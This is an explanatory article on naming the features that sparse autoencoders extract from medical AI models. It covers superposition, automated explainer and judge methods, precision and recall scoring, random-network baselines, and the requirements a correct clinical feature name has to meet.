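# Naming the features that sparse autoencoders find in medical AI models

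## What a sparse autoencoder feature is and what it means to name one

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that researchers use to break the internal activity of a larger, trained model into parts. It learns to rebuild that activity from a few active units out of a large set, and each unit is called a feature. Researchers have applied the method to medical models that process chest radiographs, tissue slides and clinical text. Many of these are foundation models, which are large models trained on broad data so that their internal representations can be used for many tasks. Researchers hope that a feature will correspond to something a clinician would recognise, such as fluid around the lung, but training yields only numbered units, such as feature 2320. To name a feature, a person or another model has to work out what it responds to, describe that in words and check the description.

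### Why single neurons are hard to read

Each layer of a neural network turns a radiograph into a list of numbers, one per neuron. This list is a vector, a point in a space with one dimension per neuron. One common version of MedCLIP, a model trained on chest radiographs and their reports, outputs 512 numbers per image.

Interpreting the numbers in such a list one at a time works badly, because a single number can respond to several different things. *Interpretability analysis on a pathology foundation model reveals biologically relevant embeddings* (Le, Shen and colleagues, 2024) examined a tissue-slide model with 384 dimensions and found that dimension 27 responded to cell size, background colour and cell shape. A unit like this is called polysemantic, while a unit that responds to only one concept is called monosemantic. *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation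 models* (2026) also describes the dimensions of current pathology models as very polysemantic.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) gives the usual explanation. It starts from the idea that a network represents a concept as a direction in the vector space, and the strength of the concept as the distance along that direction. If each concept had its own neuron, the directions would be the axes. But a network has more concepts to store than neurons. A space of $n$ dimensions has room for only $n$ perpendicular directions, but the number of *almost* perpendicular ones grows exponentially with $n$. A network can therefore store many more concepts than it has neurons if their directions overlap slightly, an arrangement called superposition. The overlap causes little interference when concepts are sparse, meaning that few of them are present in any one input.

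Elhage and colleagues showed the effect by training a tiny network to pass five concepts through two numbers. When the concepts were always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each concept was absent 80% of the time, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

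The assumption that large medical models behave the same way has some support. In *MedSAE*, Renzulli, Lepoutre and colleagues (2025) placed two radiographs in opposite corners of a blank canvas and compared MedCLIP's vector for the combined image with a weighted sum of its vectors for the separate radiographs. Over 100,000 pairs, the average cosine similarity was 0.97, where 1 means the same direction. This supports the claim that representations add linearly. The test does not measure how many concepts share the 512 dimensions, and some concepts in other networks need more than one direction.

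### How a sparse autoencoder separates the parts

An SAE tries to undo superposition. It has two halves. The encoder turns the model's vector $x$, with $d$ numbers, into a longer vector $z$, with $m$ numbers, and the decoder turns $z$ back into an approximation of $x$. In the basic version that Renzulli and colleagues used:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{enc}(x - b_{pre}) + b_{enc})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{dec}\,z + b_{pre}$$

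The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. ReLU replaces every negative number with zero. Entry $i$ of $z$ is the activation of feature $i$, which measures how strongly the feature responds to this input. Column $i$ of $W_{dec}$ is the feature's direction. Together, the features form the dictionary. Renzulli and colleagues made their dictionary 16 times as wide as MedCLIP's vector, which gives 8,192 features.

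Training looks for the weights that minimise

$$L = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sum of the activations multiplied by a constant $\lambda$, so every active feature increases the loss.

Suppose a model has two neurons and stores three things: fluid around the lung, an enlarged heart and a pacemaker. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) uses a geometry for three colours that fits this case. Fluid would have the direction (1, 0), an enlarged heart (−0.5, 0.87) and a pacemaker (−0.5, −0.87), which are as far apart as three directions in a plane can be. The first neuron's activation rises with fluid and falls with an enlarged heart or a pacemaker, so no single word describes it.

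Suppose an SAE has three features, uses these directions in both its encoder and its decoder, and has offsets of zero. A radiograph with fluid alone produces the activity (1, 0). The encoder takes the dot product of this activity with each direction and gets 1, −0.5 and −0.5, which ReLU turns into (1, 0, 0). The decoder then returns (1, 0). The activations (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) would also rebuild (1, 0), because the three directions cancel when added in equal amounts. Both sets of activations therefore have zero reconstruction error. With $\lambda$ at 0.1, the loss is 0.10 for the first set and 0.25 for the second, so training favours the first, which uses a single feature.

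If fluid and an enlarged heart are both present, the activity is (0.5, 0.87) and the encoder outputs (0.5, 0.5, 0). These are the right features at half their true strength. If all three things are present equally, the activity is (0, 0), the same as for a radiograph with none of them, so no decoder can recover which were present. This is much less of a problem in a space with hundreds of dimensions. Ivanitskiy and colleagues prove that, for suitably spread directions, a network of this form can identify any combination of active features, as long as their number doesn't exceed a limit that grows with the square root of the dimension. The method still depends on few things being present at once, and a patient in intensive care may have many.

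Later designs change how the SAE enforces sparsity. The penalty on activations also pushes them below their best values, so Abdulaal, Fry and colleagues (2024), in *An X-Ray Is Worth 15 Features*, separate deciding which features are active from estimating how strong they are. Metzger, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Application of Sparse Autoencoders to Enhance Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models*, describe two other options for clinical readers. TopK keeps only the $k$ strongest features, and JumpReLU learns a threshold below which a feature stays at zero. The SAE in *A gene informed benchmark for BioScoring of pathology foundation models* uses a TopK variant with about 64 active features per patch of tissue.

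The separation can work well on medical data. Le and colleagues expanded their 384 dimensions into 3,072 features, and the activation of feature 1736 had a correlation of 0.7 with plasma cells, a type of immune cell. The best of the original dimensions reached 0.29. The SAE receives no labels and its loss doesn't refer to any medical concept, so the researchers found the link to plasma cells through a later comparison.

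### From a feature to a name

Most naming work on chest radiographs draws on two public collections. According to its documentation, MIMIC-CXR holds 377,110 images from 227,835 studies at a Boston hospital, and each study includes a radiologist's free-text report. *CheXpert* (2019) describes 224,316 radiographs that a program labeled for a fixed set of 14 observations, using the radiologists' reports.

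The standard procedure for naming a feature has three steps. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* (Paulo, Mallen and colleagues, 2024) describes them for text. Renzulli and colleagues adapted the procedure to radiographs, and their feature 2320 can serve as the example.

First, they ran the CheXpert training images through MedCLIP and the SAE and ranked the images by the feature's activation. They took the 15 top-activating examples and another 15 starting from the median. The choice of examples affects the name. Paulo and colleagues found that names based only on top examples tend to be concise and specific but miss much of what activates the feature. Examples from every level of activation can instead produce a name too broad to mean much.

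Second, they gave the images to an explainer, the model that proposes a name. They used MedGemma, a medical vision-language model. They prompted it to name the concept that the images share in roughly five to ten words and to add a longer description. They allowed non-medical answers, such as image artifacts or patient positioning, and told it to ignore images that did not fit. For feature 2320, the answer was "Right-sided pleural effusion with possible loculations". Pleural effusion is excess fluid between the membranes around the lung, and loculations are walled-off pockets of it.

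Third, they tested the name on a fresh selection of images.

For the second step, Abdulaal and colleagues instead used an explainer language model that read the radiologists' reports for the top-activating images but never received the images. This makes good use of expert wording, but a visual pattern that radiologists seldom mention will be hard to name.

A name can also be an entry in a controlled vocabulary, a standard list of medical terms or codes. The largest is the Unified Medical Language System (UMLS), which merges other vocabularies and contains about 3.53 million concepts from 195 sources (NLM Technical Bulletin, *UMLS 2026AA Release Available*, 2026). ICD-10 is the World Health Organization's classification of diseases, and hospitals use versions of it for records and billing. Its code J90 covers "Pleural effusion, not elsewhere classified". The American version of this code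 excludes effusions due to cancer or tuberculosis, which have their own codes (AAPC, *ICD-10-CM Code for Pleural effusion, not elsewhere classified J90*). The right code therefore depends on the cause of the fluid as well as its presence.

### How to score a name

The usual test is detection. A judge, normally another language or vision-language model, receives the name and a set of inputs. Some of the inputs activate the feature and some do not, and the judge marks each one as fitting the name or not. Four counts describe the result. True positives (TP) activate the feature and fit the name, and false negatives (FN) activate it without fitting. False positives (FP) fit the name but do not activate the feature, and true negatives (TN) do neither. The detection score is most often the accuracy, the share of inputs on which the judge's mark agrees with the feature:

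$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP + TN}{TP + FP + FN + TN}$$

Renzulli and colleagues drew 30 activating and 30 non-activating images at random for each feature and used MedGemma as the judge too. They counted any activation above 0.0000001 as activating, so a name had to cover faint responses as well as strong ones. Feature 2320 scored 0.75, or 45 correct marks out of 60.

A score like this can be interpreted only if the mix of inputs is known. On a balanced set, guessing gives about 0.5. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs on language models, uses ten random text sequences and four selected for their activation. A judge that always answered "no" would score about 0.71 on this set, provided the random sequences do not activate the feature.

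Accuracy also merges two kinds of error that matter separately for naming. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, define the measures that keep them apart. Recall is the share of activating inputs that fit the name. Precision is the share of inputs fitting the name that activate the feature. F1 is their harmonic mean, which is low if either one is low:

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP + FN} \qquad \text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP + FP} \qquad F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

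Some papers instead treat the feature as a classifier for the concept, which swaps the two terms, so readers have to check which convention a paper follows.

Oikarinen and colleagues illustrate the trade-off with a neuron that activates on pets, in a set of images of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. The name "animal" has a recall of 1, because every activating image shows an animal, but its precision is only 0.5. The name "dog" has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.67. The invented counts below show the same pattern for a radiograph feature that responds mainly to fluid around the right lung, with 30 activating and 30 non-activating images.

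| Name | Activating images that fit | Non-activating images that fit | Recall | Precision | F1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large right-sided pleural effusion | 12 | 0 | 0.40 | 1.00 | 0.57 | 0.70 |
| Right-sided pleural effusion | 27 | 3 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| Pleural effusion | 29 | 12 | 0.97 | 0.71 | 0.82 | 0.78 |
| Abnormal chest radiograph | 30 | 24 | 1.00 | 0.56 | 0.71 | 0.60 |

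Each broader name fits more of the images that activate the feature, which raises recall, but it also fits more images that don't activate it, which lowers precision. Someone who looked only at activating images would prefer "Abnormal chest radiograph", the least informative of the four names.

Names based mainly on the examples that activate a feature most strongly tend to be too narrow. For features of a small language model, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Capture Language-Specific Concepts Across Diverse Languages* (2025) reports an average precision of 0.85 and a recall of 0.64. The paper's explanation is that the names describe the top-activating examples, while the test also includes weaker ones.

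### How naming became a problem in medicine

Researchers began applying SAEs to medical images in 2024. Le and colleagues presented their work on tissue slides as a first, preliminary study. Abdulaal and colleagues followed in October with chest radiographs, using the feature names to write radiology reports. Their system finds the active features in a new image and a language model compiles the descriptions into a report, so a wrong name can become a wrong statement about a patient.

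In October 2025, Renzulli and colleagues described naming and semantically grounding the features as "a major challenge across these works", referring to both studies and similar work with melanoma detectors. Semantic grounding means tying a name to evidence, such as images, measurements or expert judgement, so that others can check it. Their own attempt produced 21 distinct names with a detection accuracy of about 70% or more, from a dictionary of 8,192 features.

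Physicians may name the same feature differently, so asking them is not enough by itself to settle what it should be called. Metzger and colleagues give the example of a language model feature that activates on "chest pain", "ST segment" (part of the heart's electrical trace) and "troponin" (a blood marker of heart damage). One physician might label it "myocardial infarction" and another "unstable angina", which are different diagnoses. Few studies test whether SAE features agree with expert judgement, according to the abstract for *Histoscope*, a tool for inspecting pathology features that appeared at a machine learning conference in 2026. *Histoscope* came with a blinded study by two pathologists.

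## Why finding features is easier than naming them

An SAE can learn without labels because it is trained to reproduce the vector it receives as input. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders*, Bouzid, Bannur and colleagues (2025) trained an SAE this way on 34.7 million vectors from MAIRA-2, a Microsoft model that drafts reports on chest radiographs.

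Names have no such target, because a dictionary doesn't come with a list of correct names. The nearest substitute is the detection score, and Paulo and colleagues suggest using such scores to train better explainers. But a detection score requires a proposed name and a judge that can apply it. It also takes a lot of computation. Bouzid and colleagues had a language model judge up to 200 examples for each of 16,299 features, one example at a time, for a total of up to about 3.3 million judgements. A dictionary four times as large rebuilt the activity better, but they chose the smaller one partly because naming takes so much computation.

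### Good reconstruction does not show meaning

An SAE's training loss rewards features for rebuilding the network's activity, whatever that activity contains. *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Medical Image Representation Learning* (Wesp, Holland and colleagues, 2026) shows the consequence with a control, an untrained copy of the biomedical image model BiomedParse with random weights. The researchers ran 909,873 CT and MRI slices through this copy, the trained BiomedParse, and the general-purpose image model DINOv3, then trained 32 SAEs on the output of each network.

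They measured reconstruction with R², the share of the variation in the activity that the SAE reproduces. They also tested how well the features identify the anatomy in an image, using the area under the ROC curve (AUC), where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

| Network | R² | AUC on anatomy tasks |
|---|---|---|
| BiomedParse | 0.890–0.941 | 0.907 with the original vectors; the best SAE keeps 90.2% of this |
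| DINOv3 | 0.649–0.841 | 0.912 with the original vectors; the best SAE keeps 93.0% of this |
| BiomedParse with random weights | 0.587–0.915 | 0.606–0.651 with SAE features |

Some SAEs trained on the random network reconstructed its activity better than any SAE reconstructed DINOv3's, but their features carried little information about anatomy. Wesp and colleagues conclude that reconstruction quality alone is not enough to judge whether features have useful meaning.

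Another score measured how consistently the strongest images for each SAE's best features showed the same few organs. The random network's SAEs scored 0.038 to 0.202, and DINOv3's scored 0.356 to 0.714. BiomedParse's range, 0.036 to 0.394, overlaps with the random network's, so even this more direct measure doesn't always separate a trained network from an untrained one.

An SAE can also reconstruct activity well while missing most of the real concepts in it. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) built artificial activity from 3,200 known directions in a space of 100 dimensions, with about 20 directions active at a time. Some directions appeared much more often than others, as concepts do in real data. Four SAE designs each reproduced about 71% of the variation, but three recovered only 7–9% of the true directions, and the fourth, TopK, recovered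 43%. Almost all the directions they recovered were among the most frequent. If the activity in medical models resembles this artificial activity, an SAE could reconstruct it well and still have no feature for a rare disease.

### What makes medical features harder to name

Photographs of dogs differ from photographs of cars in many ways, so what 15 photographs have in common is often obvious. Chest radiographs all show ribs, a heart and two lungs in nearly the same places, so any 15 of them share many properties unrelated to the feature. Two of the 21 names that passed the test of Renzulli and colleagues just describe a normal radiograph, including "Normal adult chest radiograph". Findings also occur together, so a set of images may share several.

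Few explainers can sort out these possibilities. Bouzid and colleagues gave theirs no images because other researchers had questioned whether general-purpose GPT-4-series models could read chest radiographs reliably. They add that few models can answer questions about radiographs or generate altered versions of them, which would help test a guess about what a feature means. For chest radiographs, radiologists' reports can partly replace the images, but the CT and MRI collection that Wesp and colleagues used has no reports.

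Clinicians could check the names, but there are too many features to check them all. At an assumed five minutes per feature, one radiologist would need about 1,365 hours for a dictionary of 16,384 features. Renzulli and colleagues say that their feature names still need validation by medical experts, and Wesp and colleagues call expert evaluation a key next step.

### How many features received a good name in MAIRA-2

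Bouzid and colleagues' study of MAIRA-2 is unusual because they tried to name almost every feature. MAIRA-2 takes in radiographs together with text, such as the reason for the examination and the previous report. It converts these into a sequence of tokens, each a word, a piece of a word or a small part of an image. The researchers recorded the model's activity at layer 15 of 32, where each token has a vector of 4,096 numbers, and trained an SAE with 16,384 features on these vectors. Each input to this SAE is therefore the vector for one token rather than for a whole radiograph.

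A November 2024 version of GPT-4o named each feature from 50 examples, half from the top tenth of the feature's activations and half that did not activate it. For each example, the model received the text up to the token in question and the next 100 characters, with a placeholder for each image. The same model then evaluated each name on 200 examples from different patients. The activating examples in this set came from the top fifth of activations, so a name did not have to cover weak activations.

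Only 288 features (1.8%) had an F1 above 0.75, while 7,500 (46%) scored below 0.5. Bouzid and colleagues treat 0.5 as random performance, which is what a judge that flips a coin would score on a balanced set. But a judge that always answered "yes" would score 0.67 on the same set, because its recall would be 1 and its precision 0.5. Many of the features between 0.5 and 0.75 may therefore have names no better than a phrase that fits everything.

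The highest-scoring names are specific. "Elevation of the hemidiaphragm", meaning that one side of the breathing muscle sits too high, scored 0.97 for a feature that activated on only 159 of 500,000 tokens. Other high-scoring names refer to surgical clips, drainage catheters and an aorta that is twisted or calcified. Some have little to do with disease, such as the name for a feature that responds to the word "however" in a report, which scored 0.93.

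Low-scoring features most often received a generic description of radiology reporting. Seventeen of them share the name "Comparative analysis of current and prior imaging findings", with an F1 of 0.50, and six more have a nearly identical name and an F1 of 0.40. Recall was consistently higher than precision, which happens when names are too broad.

Good names also repeat. Among the 61 features with an F1 above 0.85, Bouzid and colleagues counted seven apparent repetitions, including two features named for atelectasis (partial collapse of the lung) and two for a raised hemidiaphragm. The 61 features therefore represent fewer than 61 distinct concepts.

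It is hard to say whether 1.8% is unusually low because, as Bouzid and colleagues point out, most earlier studies report scores for only some of their features.

### Is the explainer, the dictionary or the feature at fault?

The most obvious possible cause is a weak explainer, since it could not see the radiographs. Bouzid and colleagues tested this indirectly by adding the findings section of the report, which roughly describes the image. To their surprise, the number of well-named features did not rise. Replacing GPT-4o with o3-mini, a model built for step-by-step reasoning, made the results worse, although they thought a better prompt might help.

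These tests don't rule out the explainer as the source of the problem. The original text often already contained part of the findings section, so adding that section may have changed little. Reports also omit some of what is visible in an image.

The missing images may matter less than they seem to, because most of the SAE's training data was activity on text. Each image produced 1,369 tokens, but the researchers kept only the last. That left about 219 vectors per training sample, at most three of which came from images. The activity on text can still carry information about the image, because the model has already processed the image when it reaches later words.

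The explainer may also have had the wrong kind of evidence, because it looked for a pattern in the inputs and some features are easier to describe by their effect on the output. Paulo and colleagues found a feature in a general language model that makes it produce words about reputation. The inputs that activate this feature have no simple description, and its detection score was only 0.6. Some features in MAIRA-2 could similarly help prepare the next phrase of a report. Bouzid and colleagues suggest looking for such features by intervening on the model. In this study, they changed the activity only of features that already had names, with mixed success.

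Bouzid and colleagues used a Matryoshka SAE, which trains nested dictionaries together so that a small inner group learns broad features and the larger groups add detail. They accidentally reversed the group sizes, making the innermost group the largest, which seems to have slightly reduced the quality of the names. Matryoshka SAEs are also one of the three designs that recovered only 7–9% of the directions in Korznikov and colleagues' artificial data.

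Training SAEs on different data can produce more useful features. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) trained SAEs on Gemma 2, a general language model, using only medical text. The text consisted of about 195,000 questions and answers, most of them from medical examinations. They compared these SAEs with GemmaScope, a public set of SAEs trained on broader data for the same model. On medical text, the medical SAEs accounted for 15–20% more of the variation in the model's activity, and the researchers report higher F1 scores for the feature names. They argue that a dictionary of fixed size uses its capacity on common, generic patterns if it has to cover all kinds of text.

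The examples differ more in subject than in score. The medical SAE has features for infectious mononucleosis and for fractures of the femur, both with an F1 of 1.00. GemmaScope's examples include features for the word "often", with an F1 of 0.98, and for the articles "a" and "an", with an F1 of 0.94. Those names are also accurate but of little use to a clinician.

The comparison also has limits. O'Neill and colleagues scored at most 1,000 features, left out any with fewer than 250 examples and compared dictionaries of different sizes. More importantly, Bouzid and colleagues had already trained their SAE for MAIRA-2 only on radiology data, so although training on a single domain may help, a lack of it cannot explain the 1.8%.

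Many features may also have no human meaning. The random-weight control shows that an SAE produces features even from a network that has learned nothing. Some MAIRA-2 features may help rebuild vectors without matching anything a radiologist would recognise. A low detection score cannot establish that a feature has no human meaning, because a weak explainer or a poor dictionary would produce the same score.

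### The objection that SAE features are the wrong unit

Superposition is the main reason to train an SAE. In the October 2026 essay *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata argues that researchers misread the evidence for superposition and can study neurons directly. Cammarata, who works at the AI company Goodfire, helped produce some of that early evidence. He now thinks a neuron's apparently unrelated responses mostly develop from one another during training. For example, one neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself", which contains neither sequence.

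In preliminary audits of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of neuron poles have one main function. A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activation. A 2023 project he started at OpenAI had found only about 1.7% of neurons interpretable, close to the 1.8% for features in MAIRA-2. He attributes the change to better tools and newer models. If tools account for much of it, a better explainer could also make more of MAIRA-2's features interpretable, whether or not he is right about SAEs.

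Two studies published in November 2026 support parts of his case. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) had AI agents write descriptions of neurons by running experiments on them. A judge given only the description could distinguish passages that made the neuron fire from random text with 95% accuracy. This is an easy test, though, because a name as broad as "lung disease" would do well against random text but not against other radiology reports.

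*Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less. One neuron adds the name "John" both for a password-cracking program and for the author of the fourth Gospel. An earlier automated description of the neuron's inputs does not mention "John", the same problem Paulo and colleagues met with the reputation feature.

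Other researchers are unconvinced. Chris Potts of Stanford University regards the essay as little more than a hunch, according to a summary of an MIT Technology Review article in *Media Monitor* (2026). *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026) measured how many neurons 23 language models need on each token to keep their predictions almost unchanged. In the Gemma 3 family, the number rises from about 14,000 in the smallest model to 286,000 in the largest. Even if each neuron had a clear name, explaining a single word could involve a very long list of them. inneratom-ai plans a separate labelling study to test the 90% estimate.

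The objection from Cammarata and Tigges and colleagues remains untested for medical models. It concerns the hidden units inside a model's layers, whereas the two medical studies compared SAE features with the dimensions of a model's output vector. Renzulli and colleagues found their SAE features more interpretable than MedCLIP's original dimensions, and the plasma-cell result of Le and colleagues also seems to favour SAEs.

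### Experiments that would separate the explanations

Bouzid and colleagues have released their SAEs and all the feature names, so other researchers can change one part of the procedure and keep the rest the same.

| What to change | What to keep | What many more good names would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Use an explainer that sees the radiographs and tests its guesses | The SAE and the scoring test | The explainer was weak |
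| Retrain the SAE with the group sizes corrected, or with another design | The explainer and the scoring test | The dictionary was poor |
| Name MAIRA-2's own neurons instead of SAE features | The explainer and the scoring test | SAE features are the wrong unit |

If none of these changes helped, it would become more likely that many features have no human meaning. Radiologists could then examine a random sample of the low-scoring features alongside the images. If they could name most of the sample, the automated procedure would be at fault. Otherwise, the features might still reflect real patterns that radiologists have no words for, so researchers would also need to check whether the features predict anything measurable about the patients.

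Any increase in good names would also need a comparison with a random baseline. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained SAEs on language models with random weights and named the features automatically. In many settings, the names scored about as well as those from trained models. Korznikov and colleagues used trained language models but held parts of the SAE at or near random values. These SAEs scored 0.87 for naming, against 0.90 for normal ones.

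A good score can come from simple patterns in the input text. Heap and colleagues found that features from models with random weights tended to respond to one or a few particular tokens, while those from trained models became less tied to single tokens in later layers. Comparing what the names describe would therefore be more informative than counting how many pass. Wesp and colleagues did not run the naming test on their random control network, so it is unknown how many of its features would have received a convincing medical name.

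## What counts as a correct name for a medical feature

A name can have high recall and high precision and still mislead a clinician. Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP*, a survey of 138 studies, treat a feature's description as a hypothesis about its behaviour. For a medical feature, this hypothesis has to meet five requirements:

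1. The name fits the cases that activate the feature.
2. Cases that fit the name activate the feature.
3. The name still holds where the usual companions of a finding are absent.
4. The name matches what the feature does to the model's output.
5. A clinician can apply the name consistently.

### How a name can fail just one requirement

Suppose a model drafts radiology reports, and one of its features activates on right-sided pleural effusions but also on pacemakers. The name "right-sided pleural effusion" leaves out the pacemakers, so it doesn't fit all the activating cases. It can still meet the other four requirements if every right-sided effusion activates the feature, with or without a chest tube, if adding the feature's direction makes the model write about fluid on the right, and if radiologists agree on which images qualify. *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*,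 a 2023 study of explanations written by GPT-4, reports gaps like this. The neurons that activated on inputs outside their explanation mostly did so on inputs with no clear relation to it.

A name can also be too broad. If a feature activates only on large effusions, the name "pleural effusion" fits every radiograph that activates it, but also fits many radiographs with small effusions that don't. The name fails only for that reason, since it is easy to apply, holds for large effusions without a tube, and matches what the model writes.

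The third requirement matters when two things nearly always occur together. Suppose a feature responds to chest tubes, and almost every effusion in the collection has a tube. "Pleural effusion" will then have high recall and precision. Adding the feature may also make the model write about fluid, because the reports it learned from mention fluid and tubes together. The mistake appears only when a patient has an effusion but no tube. Oikarinen and colleagues rightly class this error as a name that is too broad, since some cases that fit the name don't activate the feature. But the error lowers precision only if the test set contains such cases, so it makes sense to check separately whether the feature responds to something that usually accompanies the named finding.

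A name can also wrongly include conditions that often accompany the one the feature detects. *TRAIL-UKB* (Antal, Csutora and colleagues, 2026) studied a model trained on the diagnosis histories of 502,383 people in UK Biobank, a British research database. A feature that activates on acid reflux might seem to mean "reflux with gastritis" because people with reflux often have gastritis. The researchers therefore compare how often gastritis accompanies the feature with how often it accompanies reflux in general. Gastritis belongs in the name only if the two rates differ.

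The fourth requirement is that the name describe how the feature affects the model's output. A feature might activate on every effusion and nothing else, yet adding its direction might make the model write "compared with the previous radiograph" without mentioning fluid. "Pleural effusion" would then describe what activates the feature but not its effect. *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions* (2025) reports that standard names, which are based on the inputs that activate a feature, fail to capture the feature's effect on a language model's output. Names based on the words that a feature makes more likely captured this effect better, and combining both kinds of evidence worked best overall.

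*SAEs Are Good for Steering* (2025) scores what activates a feature (the input score) separately from what the feature promotes (the output score). To calculate the output score, the researchers gave a language model the neutral prompt "In my experience," and strongly increased the feature. They then measured how much more likely the words associated with it became. Features in early layers tended to have high input scores, while high output scores appeared in later layers. A feature may therefore need a two-part description that covers both what activates it and what it promotes.

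Not everyone would require a name to describe a feature's effect on the model's output. Oikarinen and colleagues define a good explanation as an approximation of how inputs lead to activation, which does not include the output. Some medical models, such as MedCLIP, produce only a vector, so there is no effect to name until someone adds a classifier or another tool that uses the vector. Even a successful intervention can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe an experiment in which an edit changed a model's answer through a route that the unedited model did not use.

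Finally, a name can pass every automated test and still be of little use to people. A judge model might apply "slightly increased haze at the lung base" the same way every time, while radiologists disagree about how much haze is enough. *Explanations that Transfer* (2026) tested whether people could apply feature descriptions from a model that searches medical text. Five medical experts read the descriptions of 30 features and predicted whether a given passage would activate each one. Their averaged predictions were right for 27 of 30 passages. This shows that experts can apply good names as a group, but the features came from the 60 with the highest interpretability scores. Averaging also hides disagreement between experts, and a clinician using the model would usually be interpreting the name by themselves.

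### Three names for the same 50 radiographs

An invented example shows why recall and precision are not enough to choose a feature's name. The feature activates on 50 of 1,000 radiographs and has three candidate names.

| Name | Fits, of the 50 activating | Fits, of all 1,000 | Recall | Precision | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pleural effusion | 48 | 300 | 0.96 | 0.16 | 0.27 |
| Chest tube present | 46 | 60 | 0.92 | 0.77 | 0.84 |
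| Large right effusion with chest tube | 42 | 45 | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.88 |

"Pleural effusion" has the best recall, and "large right effusion with chest tube" has the best precision and F1. But the F1 ranking depends on the mix of images in the test. Suppose the researchers use the 50 activating radiographs and only 50 of the other 950, drawn at random. On average, fewer than one of the second 50 would show a chest tube. The feature hasn't changed, but "chest tube present" now scores higher than the longer name, with an F1 of about 0.95 against 0.91, based on expected counts.

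Comparing the names with each other is more informative. Every radiograph that fits the longest name also shows a chest tube. The feature activates on 42 of the 45 radiographs with both a chest tube and a large right effusion (93%), but on only 4 of the 15 with a tube and no large right effusion (27%). A chest tube alone is therefore usually not enough to activate the feature, which counts against the name "chest tube present".

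We can't tell from the table whether the name needs to mention the tube, because the table doesn't give the number of large right effusions without one. Its numbers are consistent with 4 such radiographs that all activate the feature, or with 80 of which only 4 do. In the first case, the name "large right effusion" would fit 46 of the 50 activating radiographs and 49 radiographs overall. Its F1 would be 0.93, higher than that of any name in the table. In the second case, the same name would fit 125 radiographs overall, its precision would be only 0.37, and the tube would belong in the name.

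The researchers would need to find the large right effusions without a tube and count how many activate the feature, but some collections may contain no such effusions.

### When two names fit equally well

A model might be trained only on radiographs from one hospital. If every patient there with a collapsed lung has a chest drain by the time of the radiograph, and the hospital uses drains for nothing else, then "collapsed lung" and "chest drain" fit exactly the same images. The two names have identical recall and precision, and no number of radiographs from this hospital will separate them.

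Radiographs from other hospitals could show whether a feature should be named "chest drain" or "collapsed lung". Some patients have a collapsed lung but no drain yet, and others have a drain only to remove fluid. If the feature activates on drains with or without a collapsed lung, "chest drain" is the better name. If it activates on collapsed lungs with or without a drain, "collapsed lung" is better. If it activates on either one alone, or only when both are present, the name has to mention both.

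If such radiographs aren't available, researchers can edit the ones they have, for example by removing the drain. In *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026) used targeted changes to individual attributes to check whether SAE features in general-purpose image models matched human-annotated concepts. Edits are simpler in health records, where Antal and colleagues could insert or delete a gastritis code near a reflux code and measure the feature again. An edited radiograph is less reliable evidence, because the feature may respond to traces of the editing.

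If drains and collapsed lungs always appeared together in the training images, the model never had to separate them. There is still a fact about how the trained network would respond to a radiograph with a drain and no collapsed lung, but nothing in its training favoured one response over another. A second network trained on the same images might behave identically at this hospital and differently on that radiograph. Testing a network on such a radiograph would therefore show how that network extends to new cases, but not whether it had learned "drain" or "collapsed lung" from the original images. Until someone runs the test, the most accurate name is "collapsed lung or drain, never seen apart". The name is clumsy, but it helps another hospital know what to check before using the model.

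Harnad (1990), in *The Symbol Grounding Problem*, imagines trying to learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese, where each entry leads to more symbols and never to the things they stand for. A medical vocabulary has the same limitation if its terms are explained only by other terms. Harnad proposes tying basic names to properties of sensory input that distinguish members of a category from the non-members most easily confused with them. For "collapsed lung", those non-members include patients who have a chest drain but no collapse, so a few of these cases are more useful than many typical ones. Harnad wanted symbols whose meaning doesn't depend on human interpretation, but a feature's name only has to be meaningful to the people who use it.

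The other problem comes from W. V. Quine's *Word and Object* (1960). A linguist hears speakers of an unknown language say "gavagai" when a rabbit appears and translates it as "rabbit". "Undetached rabbit part" would fit the same occasions, and *Quine's indeterminacies* (2013) explains that Quine saw no objective basis for choosing between them. The hospital's problem is easier because a drain can exist without a collapsed lung, while a rabbit never appears without its parts. A closer medical parallel is the choice between "pleural fluid" and "the shadow cast by pleural fluid". No radiograph shows one without the other, so no test on radiographs could distinguish them, but a clinician reading the name doesn't need to choose.

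### Appearance, finding, diagnosis and cause

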